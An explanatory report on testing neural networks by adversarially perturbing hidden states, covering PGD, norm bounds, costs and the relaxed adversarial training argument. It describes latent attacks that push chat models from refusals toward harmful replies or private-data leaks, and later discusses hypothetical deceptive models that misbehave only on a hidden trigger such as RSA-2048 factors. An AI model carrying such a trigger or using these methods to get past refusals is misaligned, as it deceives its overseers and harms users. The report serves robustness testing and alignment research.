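# Adversarial perturbation of hidden states as a test for failures in neural networks

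## Hidden states, adversarial examples and inconsistent answers

A neural network computes its answer in stages, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The lists between the input and the answer are the network's hidden states. In adversarial perturbation of hidden states, a tester runs the network part of the way on an unchanged input, adds a small vector to the hidden state and lets the network finish. The tester uses an optimization procedure to search for a vector that makes the answer wrong. Testers usually look for a network's mistakes by changing the input instead, for example by rewording a question, adding typing errors or altering an image.

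Testers perturb hidden states because they can't try every input. If a small perturbation makes a model give a bad answer, some ordinary input that nobody thought of may do the same. It may not, though, because the perturbation can put the network in a state that no real input would produce.

### From a prompt to an answer

In an example from *VISIT* (2023), GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, correctly completes the prompt "Buenos Aires is the capital of" with "Argentina". GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current chat assistants.

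A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table replaces that number with a vector, called the token's embedding, and the model adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, according to *VASAE* (2026).

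The vectors then pass through the layers. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "of" can take in something from "Buenos Aires". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to the running vector, so that a layer takes the vectors h and computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

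The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. For a ten-token prompt, the hidden state of GPT-2 small after any layer is ten vectors of 768 numbers each.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix, which gives one score for each of the 50,257 tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the results by their sum. If the program always picks the most likely token and "Argentina" has the highest probability, the next word is "Argentina". To produce a longer answer, the program appends the new token to the input and runs the model again.

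Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector that a tester adds to the stream enters the computation in the same way. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. If the tester adds a vector after layer 4 of GPT-2 small, all eight remaining layers can therefore read it.

An image classifier's input is already a list of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each layer slides the same small set of weights across the whole picture and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. In the plain version, each layer's output replaces the previous layer's output instead of being added to a running sum. Early layers respond to edges and deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns, a finding that Barez, Wu and colleagues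 (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. The last layer turns the final hidden state into a score for each label.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make an image classifier fail with a change to the image that people could hardly see. They found the change by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change often caused errors in a second network trained on different images. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

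Adversarial examples can be found using the gradient of the loss, the number used in training to measure how wrong a network's output is. The gradient with respect to the pixels lists how fast the loss would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel by the same tiny amount, ε, making it brighter where the gradient was positive and darker where it was negative. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can record, the classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

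Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple linear model to explain why small changes to the input can have a large effect on the output. If a network's output were just a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m, then changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum would raise it by ε × m × n. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

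Random noise has no such effect, because its changes mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, random noise shifts the total by roughly ε × m × √n, which for that image is nearly 400 times less than the adversarial shift. For a single hidden vector of 768 numbers, the factor is about 28. Real networks are not weighted totals, so these ratios are only a rough guide, but an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits supports the same conclusion. A network with ordinary training misread 89.4% of their adversarial images. Training on images with random noise left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

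Adversarial examples can exist in a network before any training, so they are not a sign that it has learned something peculiar. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved this for convolutional networks with random weights in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. Under conditions on depth, layer width and the nonlinear function, a single gradient step flips the output with probability at least 0.95. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a nearly imperceptible change to an image still misled a multimodal reasoning model, even though the model's reasoning included operations such as zooming in on the picture.

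### Why gradients work on pixels and hidden states but not on words

The gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an input. A pixel value can change by a small amount, such as from 0.500 to 0.507, but text is made of discrete tokens. Replacing token 318 with token 319 may substitute an entirely unrelated word, and there is no token between them.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes a second difficulty with text. Numerical distance is a tolerable measure of how much a person would notice a change to an image, but not a change to text, because inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

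Attackers have found ways around the first problem. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient to estimate which character change would raise the loss most, then searched over sequences of actual changes. In a news item about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from 57% confidence in the label "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". Guo and colleagues optimized a table of probabilities for the token at each position, then drew texts from it until one fooled the model. Both methods use the gradient to guide the search, but they must produce a real text, and a change that seems harmful based on the gradient may turn out to be harmless in that text.

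Gradient methods apply directly to hidden states because everything after the lookup table is continuous, in a language model as much as in an image classifier. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the embeddings as the first hidden state of a language model, since they are the earliest place where these methods can be used directly.

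GPT-2 small accepts 50,257^10 different ten-token prompts, and each produces exactly one hidden state at a given layer. A tester who adds vectors to these states can move anywhere in the continuous space around them, where most points correspond to no prompt of that length. Casper and colleagues make the general point that the map from one layer to the next usually does not cover the whole space, so real inputs can produce only some hidden states, called reachable states. They see the unreachable states as an advantage, because these states may expose failures that a search over inputs would miss. However, a failure found by perturbing hidden states does not come with an input that causes it.

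### Inconsistent answers and failure points

The failures of most interest here are often subtle inconsistencies. A model is inconsistent when two inputs with the same meaning get answers that differ in content or quality. For example, a chat assistant might give a clear warning about bleeding when asked, "Is it safe to take ibuprofen while on warfarin?" When another user writes, "I take warfarin, can I have an ibuprofen for my headache?", it might give a dose and advise eating something first, even though this user needs the same warning.

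Differences in wording do not count as inconsistency, nor do differences caused by random sampling among likely tokens. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used deterministic decoding, which removes this randomness, and still found conflicting answers in up to 47% of their sets of equivalent questions.

A model can be split at a layer into a first part f and a second part g, so that its answer to an input x is g(f(x)), where f(x) is the hidden state. A latent perturbation is a vector δ that the tester adds to the hidden state, so the answer becomes g(f(x) + δ). The tester keeps the length of δ below a limit ε, called the norm bound. A failure point is a hidden state within ε of f(x) at which the output is wrong or contradicts the output on x.

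Let x be the first question about ibuprofen. The second question has its own hidden state. (The two prompts may differ in length, so the natural comparison is between the vectors at their final positions.) If the second state lies within ε of the first, it is a reachable failure point, and a search around the first question could in principle find it without anyone having written the second question. But the search might stop at a different failure point that no question produces. The two states might also be more than ε apart, in which case the search could not reach the second one.

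Changes in meaning are also harder to detect in hidden states than in images. A person can see that the altered panda is still a panda, but can't tell by looking at an altered hidden state whether it still represents the same prompt. If δ turns the state for "Buenos Aires is the capital of" into something close to the state for "Santiago is the capital of", then "Chile" is a correct answer to a different prompt, yet it counts as a failure under the definition. The norm bound is supposed to prevent this, but it can do so only if nearby hidden states have similar meanings.

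### Ways of looking for such failures

The oldest approach is to alter the input directly, with typing errors, extra text or changed pixels. Testers make some alterations by a fixed rule and use an attack such as *HotFlip* to find others. Every failure found this way comes from a real input that the tester can show to anyone.

A newer approach uses another language model to write paraphrases. *perturber* (2026) presents a testing service that offers several kinds, separate from its rule-based typos, including new vocabulary, rearranged grammar, plainer language and translation into a foreign language and back. Such paraphrases can change the meaning. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases and discarded those that shared too many words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate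 classifier checked that each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the verdicts 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset, but no comparable check exists for hidden states.

A tester with access to the hidden states can also add random noise to them. This takes little compute because it needs no gradient, but by the arithmetic above, the noise rarely points in a harmful direction. It is more useful as a control. Casper and colleagues trained models under random perturbations of the same length as their adversarial ones, to separate the effect of the chosen direction from the effect of perturbation itself.

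From here on, this report covers optimized perturbations, which use gradients to find a harmful direction, usually through many small steps. They are easy to confuse with activation steering, which also adds a vector to a hidden state but chooses that vector differently. Models sometimes represent a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. Barez and colleagues cite one in the residual stream that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests. Someone who steers a model picks such a direction because of what it represents, and typically adds the same vector whatever the prompt. To find an adversarial perturbation, the tester instead optimizes a loss. In the basic form of the test, the tester does this separately for each input and doesn't need to know what the resulting vector represents, if anything.

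Both techniques require the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, because inserting a vector and computing the gradient are impossible without them. Developers have published the weights of many models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models, with 36 and 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers per token. The smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has, though computing gradients takes more. If a model's weights are private, only the developer and people it gives access to can run the test. Others can still try typos and paraphrases through a chat window.

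## How a latent perturbation is computed and what it costs

To search for a latent perturbation, a tester must choose a loss to maximize or minimize, a norm bound ε, where in the model to add the vector, and how many steps to take. There is little theory to guide the last two choices.

### Untargeted and targeted searches

As before, f and g are the parts of the model below and above the chosen layer. Let y be the right answer to an input x. In an untargeted search, the kind that Casper and colleagues ran, the tester looks for the vector δ that makes the loss on the right answer as large as possible:

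maximize L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ is usually Euclidean length. For a language model, L is usually −log P(y), where P(y) is the probability that the perturbed model assigns to y. If y has several tokens, the program feeds in the prompt and the whole answer together, then adds up the negative log probabilities of the answer tokens, each given the tokens before it. The model doesn't have to generate any text during the search.

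A tester who doesn't know the right answer can use the model's own unperturbed answer as y. A successful search then finds a perturbed answer that contradicts the original but isn't necessarily wrong.

A higher loss on y doesn't by itself show that the model has failed. If y is "Argentina" and the perturbed model outputs "the country of Argentina", the loss goes up but the meaning stays the same, so someone still has to check the output.

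In a targeted search, the tester picks a wrong answer ỹ and makes it as likely as possible:

minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, ỹ might be "Yes, take 400 mg with food." Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, pushed towards a wrong answer and away from the right one at once. Their prompts were harmful requests, each with a refusal y and a harmful reply ỹ, and the search minimized

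−log P(ỹ) − log(1 − P(y)).

Suppose the refusal starts with probability 0.9 and the harmful reply with 0.01. The loss is then 4.6 + 2.3 = 6.9. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.7. (Real replies run to many tokens, so their probabilities are far smaller.)

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, searched for perturbations that would make a model disclose private information. Their models answered questions about a private document, and the perturbation raised the probability that an answer would include names, dates or other details that a detection program had marked as sensitive.

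A targeted search makes the outputs easier to check, because the tester has defined in advance what counts as a failure. But it finds only failures that the tester thought of. It also risks answer forcing, in which a perturbation with a loose enough bound can directly produce almost any answer, regardless of what the model has learned.

### Projected gradient descent

Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. both search for the perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD), which they take from a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry et al.

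1. The program runs f on the input once, stores the hidden state h = f(x), and sets δ to zero or to a small random vector.
2. It runs g on h + δ and computes the loss.
3. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, one number for each coordinate. The model's weights stay as they are.
4. The program moves δ a small step along the gradient in an untargeted search, or against it in a targeted one.
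5. If δ is now longer than ε, the program multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖. This keeps the direction and brings the length back to ε.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then has the model generate an answer with the final δ applied.

In a toy example, the hidden state is h = (2, 1), and the model chooses between a right answer, A, and a wrong answer, B. The margin is the score of A minus the score of B, and the model answers A as long as the margin is positive. If the margin is w·h with w = (3, −4), it equals 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2.

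The margin falls fastest if h moves in the direction opposite to w. Since w has length 5, each unit moved in that direction lowers the margin by 5, so reducing the margin from 2 to 0 takes a distance of 2/5 = 0.4. The perturbation is therefore −0.4 × (3, −4)/5 = (−0.24, 0.32). It moves the hidden state to (1.76, 1.32), where the margin is 5.28 − 5.28 = 0. No shorter perturbation brings the margin to 0, so a tester who sets ε to 0.3 will find no failure.

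With ε = 0.5 and steps of length 0.2, PGD passes that point and then reaches the bound. The last column shows the softmax of the two scores.

| Step | δ before shrinking | δ after shrinking | Margin | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | (−0.12, 0.16) | (−0.12, 0.16) | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (−0.24, 0.32) | (−0.24, 0.32) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (−0.36, 0.48) | (−0.30, 0.40) | −0.5 | 0.38 |

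Further steps change nothing, because each one pushes δ outwards along the same line and the shrinking brings it back.

In this example the gradient points the same way everywhere, so one long step would have worked as well. In a real network the layers above the perturbation are not linear, so the gradient changes as δ moves. PGD therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. The changing gradient also makes an unsuccessful search less conclusive. In the toy model, a search that finds no failure at ε = 0.3 shows that none exists within that distance, but in a real network the search may only have stopped too early or got stuck.

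An experiment in *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many steps are enough. The researchers steered language models towards a topic, then used gradients to find four artificial token vectors that would remove the topic from the replies. After 64 steps, the loss was still falling for every steering method they attacked. On their own model, MANCELLE-3B, they continued to 256 steps, which lowered the loss slightly further but removed no more of the topic. A tester should therefore check how the loss changed during an unsuccessful search before concluding that the model is robust.

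### The random control

A perturbation of length 0.4 directed against w removes the toy model's whole margin. A random vector of the same length typically has a smaller effect, by a factor of about the square root of the number of dimensions, as with noise in images. Llama-2-7B's hidden vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the factor is about 64. If w still has length 5 and the margin is still 2, a random vector of length 0.4 typically changes the margin by about 0.03, and half the time it makes the margin larger. A random vector would need a length of about 26 to typically change the margin as much as the optimized vector does.

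Trying more random vectors helps very little. The most harmful of 16 random draws does about 1/36 as much harm as the optimized vector, compared with 1/64 for a typical single draw. Fewer than one draw in a billion would reach a tenth of the optimized vector's effect.

The basic control is to test random perturbations of the same length as the one the search found. Suppose a tester reports that a perturbation of length 6 made a model give dangerous advice. Any vector of that length might have done this by damaging the hidden state so badly that the later layers produce nonsense. If random vectors of length 6 at the same layer and positions also ruin the answers, the bound is too loose. If they leave the answers intact, the failure depends on the direction that the search found. The control can't show whether a real input would move the hidden state in that direction.

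*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) applies the same idea to text, using GPT-2. For each token that a gradient-guided attack replaced, the researchers also tried a random token in the same position, so the two versions differed only in how the replacement was chosen.

Random vectors are a lenient control because they spread their length over all directions, including those along which hidden states hardly vary. A tester can make the control stricter by using the difference between the hidden states of two unrelated real inputs, rescaled to length ε, since this vector lies along directions in which real hidden states differ.

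### Where to add the vector

The effect of a perturbation depends on the layer where it is applied. At the last layer, the hidden state feeds almost directly into the output scores, as in the toy model, so a perturbation there can do little except raise the scores of some answers and lower others. This makes answer forcing easy. A perturbation at an early layer passes through the attention and MLP parts of all the later layers, so it can change the information the model uses to compute its answer.

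Casper and colleagues chose their layers by trial, settling on layer 3 of 24 in the text classifier DeBERTa-v3-large and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat. In the image classifier ResNet-50, they perturbed the activations that follow the last convolutional block. They also tried perturbing intermediate results inside Llama's attention blocks, but training with perturbations to the residual stream consistently produced more robust or more accurate models. The best layer for training may not be the best one for finding failures that real inputs can cause.

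Sheshadri and colleagues typically got better results from perturbing several layers at once. In Llama-2-7B-chat they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own bound, and optimized the four perturbations together. The total shift can exceed ε because the residual stream carries earlier perturbations to later layers. Four vectors of length ε can add up to a shift of 4ε by the last of the four layers, not counting amplification by the layers in between.

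They perturbed only the positions of the prompt, not those of the answer. Their training method used one reply to compute the search's loss and another to train the model, so only the prompt was common to both. The restriction also makes sense for testing, because a perturbation at the answer's positions could push the model towards each next token separately, which would be another form of answer forcing. A perturbation of the prompt can affect the answer only through attention, as the prompt itself does.

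Even so, the search can adjust 81,920 numbers for a prompt of 20 tokens, since each token's vector has 4,096. The bound may apply to each token's vector separately or to all of them together. If each of the 20 vectors can have length up to 6, the whole perturbation can have length up to 6 × √20, or about 27. Two testers who both report a bound of 6 may therefore have allowed very different perturbations.

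The tester can compute a new perturbation for every input or look for one that works on many. For a shared perturbation, the program adds up the losses over a set of inputs and follows the gradient of the sum. Castillo and colleagues optimized their artificial tokens this way on one set of prompts, then appended them to ten new ones. The tokens worked about as well on the new prompts as on those used in the search. With one way of steering MANCELLE-3B, the replies to the new prompts kept 81% of their original score for the topic, against 75% for the search prompts. With another, the figures were 81% and 82%. A shared perturbation is harder to find, but it can't depend on the peculiarities of a single prompt, and it can be applied to new prompts without another search.

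### Keeping the hidden state in a plausible range

A short perturbation can still push individual activations to values that no real input produces. Casper and colleagues reduced this risk by clipping every perturbed activation to the range between the smallest and largest activations in the unperturbed batch. This is a weak restriction. One range covers all the neurons, so a neuron whose activations are normally small can still move far beyond its usual values. Even if every activation is within its usual range, there may be no input that produces that combination.

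Castillo and colleagues measured how much a search can gain by leaving the range that real tokens span. In MANCELLE-3B, each token supplies an ordinary embedding and 14 more vectors that enter the attention parts of various layers. When the search could set all 15 vectors freely, the replies kept only 29% of their score for the topic, but more than a third of the numbers in the 14 extra vectors lay outside that range. When the search could use only weighted averages of real tokens, the replies kept 90%, even though this search ran for four times as many steps. When the researchers then replaced each average with its most heavily weighted token, the replies kept 99%. In this case, nearly all of the attack's effect came from vectors that no text could have supplied.

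### Why perturbation size has no common unit

Papers often give ε as a bare number. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models with perturbations bounded by 6.0, using 16 PGD steps at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Duddu and He used a bound of 2.0 and 8 steps, at four layers about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the way up. Both teams used Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. In that model, Duddu and He's percentages correspond to layers 8, 19, 29 and 38, while the other team's deepest layer, 24, is only a little past the middle.

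Whether a perturbation of length 6.0 is large depends on the length of the hidden vector it is added to. Castillo and colleagues measured the median length of the residual-stream vector about three-quarters of the way up each of their models. The median was 13 in SmolLM3-3B, 127 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 228 in a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and 7,459 in MANCELLE-3B. A perturbation of length 6.0 is 46% of the median in SmolLM3-3B and 0.08% in MANCELLE-3B.

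They therefore set the size of each perturbation as a multiple of the typical length of the model's hidden-state vectors, up to 2. Their perturbations came from activation steering rather than PGD, but the problem of units is the same. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) scales steering vectors in Qwen3-1.7B the same way. Near the top of that model, the residual-stream vector has an average length of about 1,640, so sizes from 500 to 3,000 become ratios from 0.31 to 1.84. The length varies by only about 15% between inputs, so a single average works for most of them.

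The tester must measure the hidden state's length at the exact point where the perturbation is added. In the experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, the last hidden state stored by the software had already been rescaled, but the perturbation was added before rescaling, so the ratio of the perturbation's length to the stored state's length would be meaningless.

Using one ε for several models can affect them very unevenly. Assogba and colleagues trained four models with the same settings. Llama-3.1-8B lost 48 points on a 100-point measure of ordinary usefulness, while Qwen2.5-7B lost fewer than 2. Differences in the length of their hidden vectors may be one reason, but the models differ in many other ways.

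A bound can also be so loose that it never takes effect. Both 2026 teams used a learning rate of 0.001. Some optimizers, such as Adam, move each coordinate by roughly the learning rate at every step. Starting from zero, 16 such steps would move a coordinate by about 0.016, and a vector of 4,096 coordinates by a distance of about 1. A bound of 6.0 on that vector would have no effect, because the number of steps would already limit how far it moved. It is therefore useful to report the length δ reached as well as ε.

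Equal distances in different directions may not be equally unusual, and dividing by the typical length of the hidden vector doesn't correct for this. Suppose that, across real inputs, the first number in the toy model's hidden state has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5. The perturbations (−0.24, 0.32) and (−0.60, 0.05) both reduce the margin to zero, but the first perturbation moves the second number by more than half a standard deviation. The second perturbation is therefore shorter when measured in standard deviations, at 0.32 against 0.65, even though its ordinary length is greater, at 0.60 against 0.40.

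Casper and colleagues tried a normalized distance, scaling each coordinate of the perturbation by that coordinate's standard deviation in the batch. They set a minimum scale so that nearly constant coordinates could still move. The results did not clearly differ from those with unnormalized distance.

Sheshadri and colleagues used a whitened distance. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations vary together, then measured the perturbation along each direction in units of the activations' variation in that direction. They tested this while training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less than it did when they used ordinary length, but it kept more of its general ability. But they also switched to updating only a small set of added weights, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the distance.

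Neither result settles how to choose ε. Casper and colleagues note as a limitation of their work that perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. Another variant of the method constrains the model's loss instead of the perturbation's length.

### What a search costs

The main computation is the PGD search, which reruns only the layers after the perturbation. If the tester perturbs the model after layer 8 of 32, the first 8 layers run once and the program stores the result. Each PGD step then runs the other 24 layers forward and backward, which is three-quarters of a full pass in each direction. Sixteen steps therefore take 16 × 24/32 = 12 full forward-and-backward passes, plus a quarter of a forward pass at the start. In general, K steps after layer ℓ of N take about K × (N − ℓ)/N full passes, so sixteen steps take 16 passes at the embeddings and 4 after layer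 24.

If the tester perturbs several layers together, the lowest one determines how much compute is needed, because the gradient has to be propagated back to it. Assogba and colleagues include the embeddings, so their 16 steps take as much compute as 16 full passes. Duddu and He start about a fifth of the way up the network, so their 8 steps take as much as about 6.5 full passes.

When the weights stay fixed, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Twelve full passes, each forward and backward, therefore take about as much as 24 forward passes, or as testing 24 more prompts with answers of the same length. For a model with 8 billion weights and 100 tokens of text, this is about 40 trillion operations, which take a data-centre GPU about a second even at a small fraction of its rated speed.

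The number of passes is only a rough guide to computing time. Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which trains a model against harmful text suffixes found by search. Their method needed over 700 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

The count also leaves out other requirements, including access to the weights and extra memory. In ordinary use, a program can discard most intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them, but backpropagation needs those from every layer above the perturbation. For 24 layers, the residual stream alone takes about 0.2 megabytes per token, and the results inside the attention and MLP parts take several times more. This is minor for a short question but a serious burden for a long document. A program can save memory by storing only some of the results and recomputing the rest, which adds at most one forward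 pass to each step. Sheshadri and colleagues completed each of their training runs on a single GPU in under 12 hours, so a similar GPU is more than enough for a test without training.

Choosing the settings can take more work than the search itself. Suppose a tester tries the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with five bounds at each. One search takes 16, 12, 8 and 4 passes at these positions, respectively, so the sweep takes 200 passes per input. Duddu and He describe their tuning as an extensive grid search, and Casper and colleagues found that training under latent perturbations took more effort to configure than training under perturbed inputs. Castillo and colleagues used a pilot on three topics to choose a step size for every combination of model and steering method, partly because embedding scale differed about 3,000-fold between models. In a test for failures, the pilot should use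 inputs that are not in the test, because a tester who keeps loosening the bound until a particular prompt fails will eventually find a failure.

Finally, someone has to judge the outputs, and automatic graders are unreliable. Sheshadri and colleagues checked one grader's results by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it labelled successful may have failed. Success rates changed a great deal when they used a second grader. For one type of text attack on Llama-2-7B-chat, the rate was 21% with the first grader and 95% with the second.

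A large latent perturbation can destroy a model's ability to write. When Castillo and colleagues subtracted vectors twice as long as the typical hidden vector, every model lost nearly all its fluency. They therefore counted a topic as removed, when comparing methods, only at strengths where the replies kept at least 80% of their original fluency score. A test for wrong answers needs a similar rule, because a model that writes gibberish about warfarin has not given the dangerous advice the tester was looking for.

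## What theory lets one infer from a success or a failure

A search over hidden states tests only the part of the model above the perturbed layer. To draw a conclusion about real inputs, a tester needs an argument that connects them to the hidden states. That argument is valid, but a search by gradient descent rarely satisfies its premises.

### The relaxation argument

Let X be the set of inputs that concern the tester, such as every way of asking whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Let S be a set of hidden states at one layer. As before, f computes the hidden state from the input and g computes the output from the hidden state. The argument has three premises:

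1. An input affects the output only through the hidden state at that layer.
2. S contains f(x) for every x in X.
3. The model does not fail at any state in S.

It follows that the model does not fail on any input in X. This argument uses a relaxation in the mathematical sense, replacing a set that is hard to search with a larger one that is easier to search. The extra states can cause false alarms. If the model fails at a state in S that no input in X produces, premise 3 is false, even though the model may handle every input in X correctly.

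Premise 1 is true of a transformer if "the hidden state" means the residual-stream vectors at all positions, because the later layers receive information about the input only through those vectors. If the answer is longer than one token, the premise applies separately to the forward pass that produces each token, and the input to each pass includes the answer so far.

The argument also needs a definition of failure that applies to every state in S. If S contains the states of both the Buenos Aires prompt and the Santiago prompt, no single answer is right for all of S. Either the same answer must be right for every state in S, or the failure must be something the model should never do, whatever the input.

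### From described inputs to altered activations

The people who first applied this argument to AI safety had the second kind of failure in mind. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wanted to guarantee that a model would never behave unacceptably, even on very rare inputs. Evan Hubinger developed the proposal at OpenAI, with Christiano's guidance, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). In this framework, honest mistakes are acceptable but deliberate deception is not. A careless answer about warfarin would therefore pass, so the original proposal covers fewer kinds of failure than a test for inconsistency.

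Christiano started from adversarial training, in which a second program, the adversary, finds inputs that make the model misbehave, and training penalizes the model for that misbehavior. The adversary can't always construct such an input. In Christiano's example, quoted in *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a model behaves badly only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody had publicly factored. Even an adversary that understands the model perfectly can't write down this input, but someone might publish the factors after the model is in use.

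Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe an input without producing it, as in "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He called such a description a pseudo-input. He required that a good model be able to behave acceptably on every permitted pseudo-input, and that the adversary be able to find a bad one easily if any exists. Giving the adversary more freedom makes the second requirement easier to meet and the first harder. If the adversary may describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", no model can pass. Answer forcing is the same problem in hidden states, where every model fails if the bound on the perturbation is loose enough.

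Hubinger changed the proposal by weighting each description by how likely it is to come true. He approximated the probability of unacceptable behaviour in use by the largest value, over all descriptions α, of

P(an input fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α).

If 1 input in 10,000 fits a description and the model misbehaves on half of those, the description accounts for failures on 1 input in 20,000. A description that no input can fit adds nothing to the failure rate, however badly the model would behave if one did.

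Nobody can run a model on a description of a situation, so an overseer has to work out from the model's internals what it would do. Hubinger concluded that the approach was unlikely to work without much better tools for understanding those internals. A commenter objected that the adversary has to think of a bad situation in advance, while the model only has to react when it arises. But the commenter added that a model planning to misbehave in some situation must already represent that situation internally, where an adversary with good enough tools might find it. This doesn't help with inconsistent answers, because a model that mishandles one wording of a question usually hasn't planned to.

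Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed letting the adversary change the model's activations directly. The altered hidden state then serves as the description, "an input that produces this state", and the tester can run the rest of the model on it. For the RSA-2048 model, the adversary only needs to find and flip the internal switch that turns on the bad behaviour, so it no longer needs the factors.

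Jermyn saw that this makes it easy for the adversary to force an answer, especially near the output. So he suggested barring it from the last few layers, letting it change only perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. He expected researchers to find the exact limits by experimenting on small models; if the adversary always wins, the limits are too loose.

### Inputs outside the ball

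In the basic test, S is the ball of all states within ε of f(x) for one input x. Premise 2 then requires the hidden state of every input of concern to lie in that ball.

Suppose three rewordings of a question have hidden states at distances 4, 7 and 9 from the original's, and a prompt with a different meaning lies at distance 6. A perturbation bound of 9 covers all three rewordings but also the prompt that calls for a different answer. A bound of 5 excludes that prompt, along with two of the rewordings. No single bound separates the rewordings from the other prompt, and a tester can measure these distances only for rewordings that someone has already written.

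A ball around one prompt's hidden state can't contain the hidden state of a prompt with a different length, because the two have different dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the hidden state of a ten-token prompt has 7,680 numbers and that of an eleven-token prompt has 8,448. Comparing only the vectors at the final positions avoids the mismatch, but it breaks premise 1, because the later layers also use the vectors at the other positions. After the last attention step, the final vector alone determines the next token, but that is also where answer forcing is easiest.

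The argument also holds when S consists of many balls, each around the state of a different real input. A tester can therefore cover prompts of several lengths and wordings, but the conclusion still applies only to inputs whose states fall inside one of the balls.

### Failures that the search misses

Premise 3 concerns every state in S, but PGD visits only a few of them. It can miss a failure close to where it started.

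Suppose the margin between the right and wrong answers is 2 − 10 × max(0, h₁ − 1), where h₁ is the first number in the hidden state. The margin stays at 2 until h₁ passes 1, and the model fails once h₁ exceeds 1.2. A search that starts at h₁ = 0 with ε = 1.5 could therefore reach a failure, but the gradient at the starting point is zero, so PGD never moves. Starting from random points hardly helps in a large model. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1.5 typically changes h₁ by about 0.02, and the gradient stays zero until h₁ passes 1. Many real networks use smoother functions, whose gradient would be tiny instead of zero, but PGD may then follow larger gradients in other directions.

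A commenter on Jermyn's post described a hypothetical model with one activation that becomes very large when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and otherwise stays small. If the adversary may make only a small change to each activation, it can't make this one large directly. It would have to find a combination of small changes in earlier layers that drives the activation up, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the adversary could make a few large changes or many small ones. Jermyn agreed that this was a good point and suggested adding the size of the changes to the quantity that the adversary minimizes.

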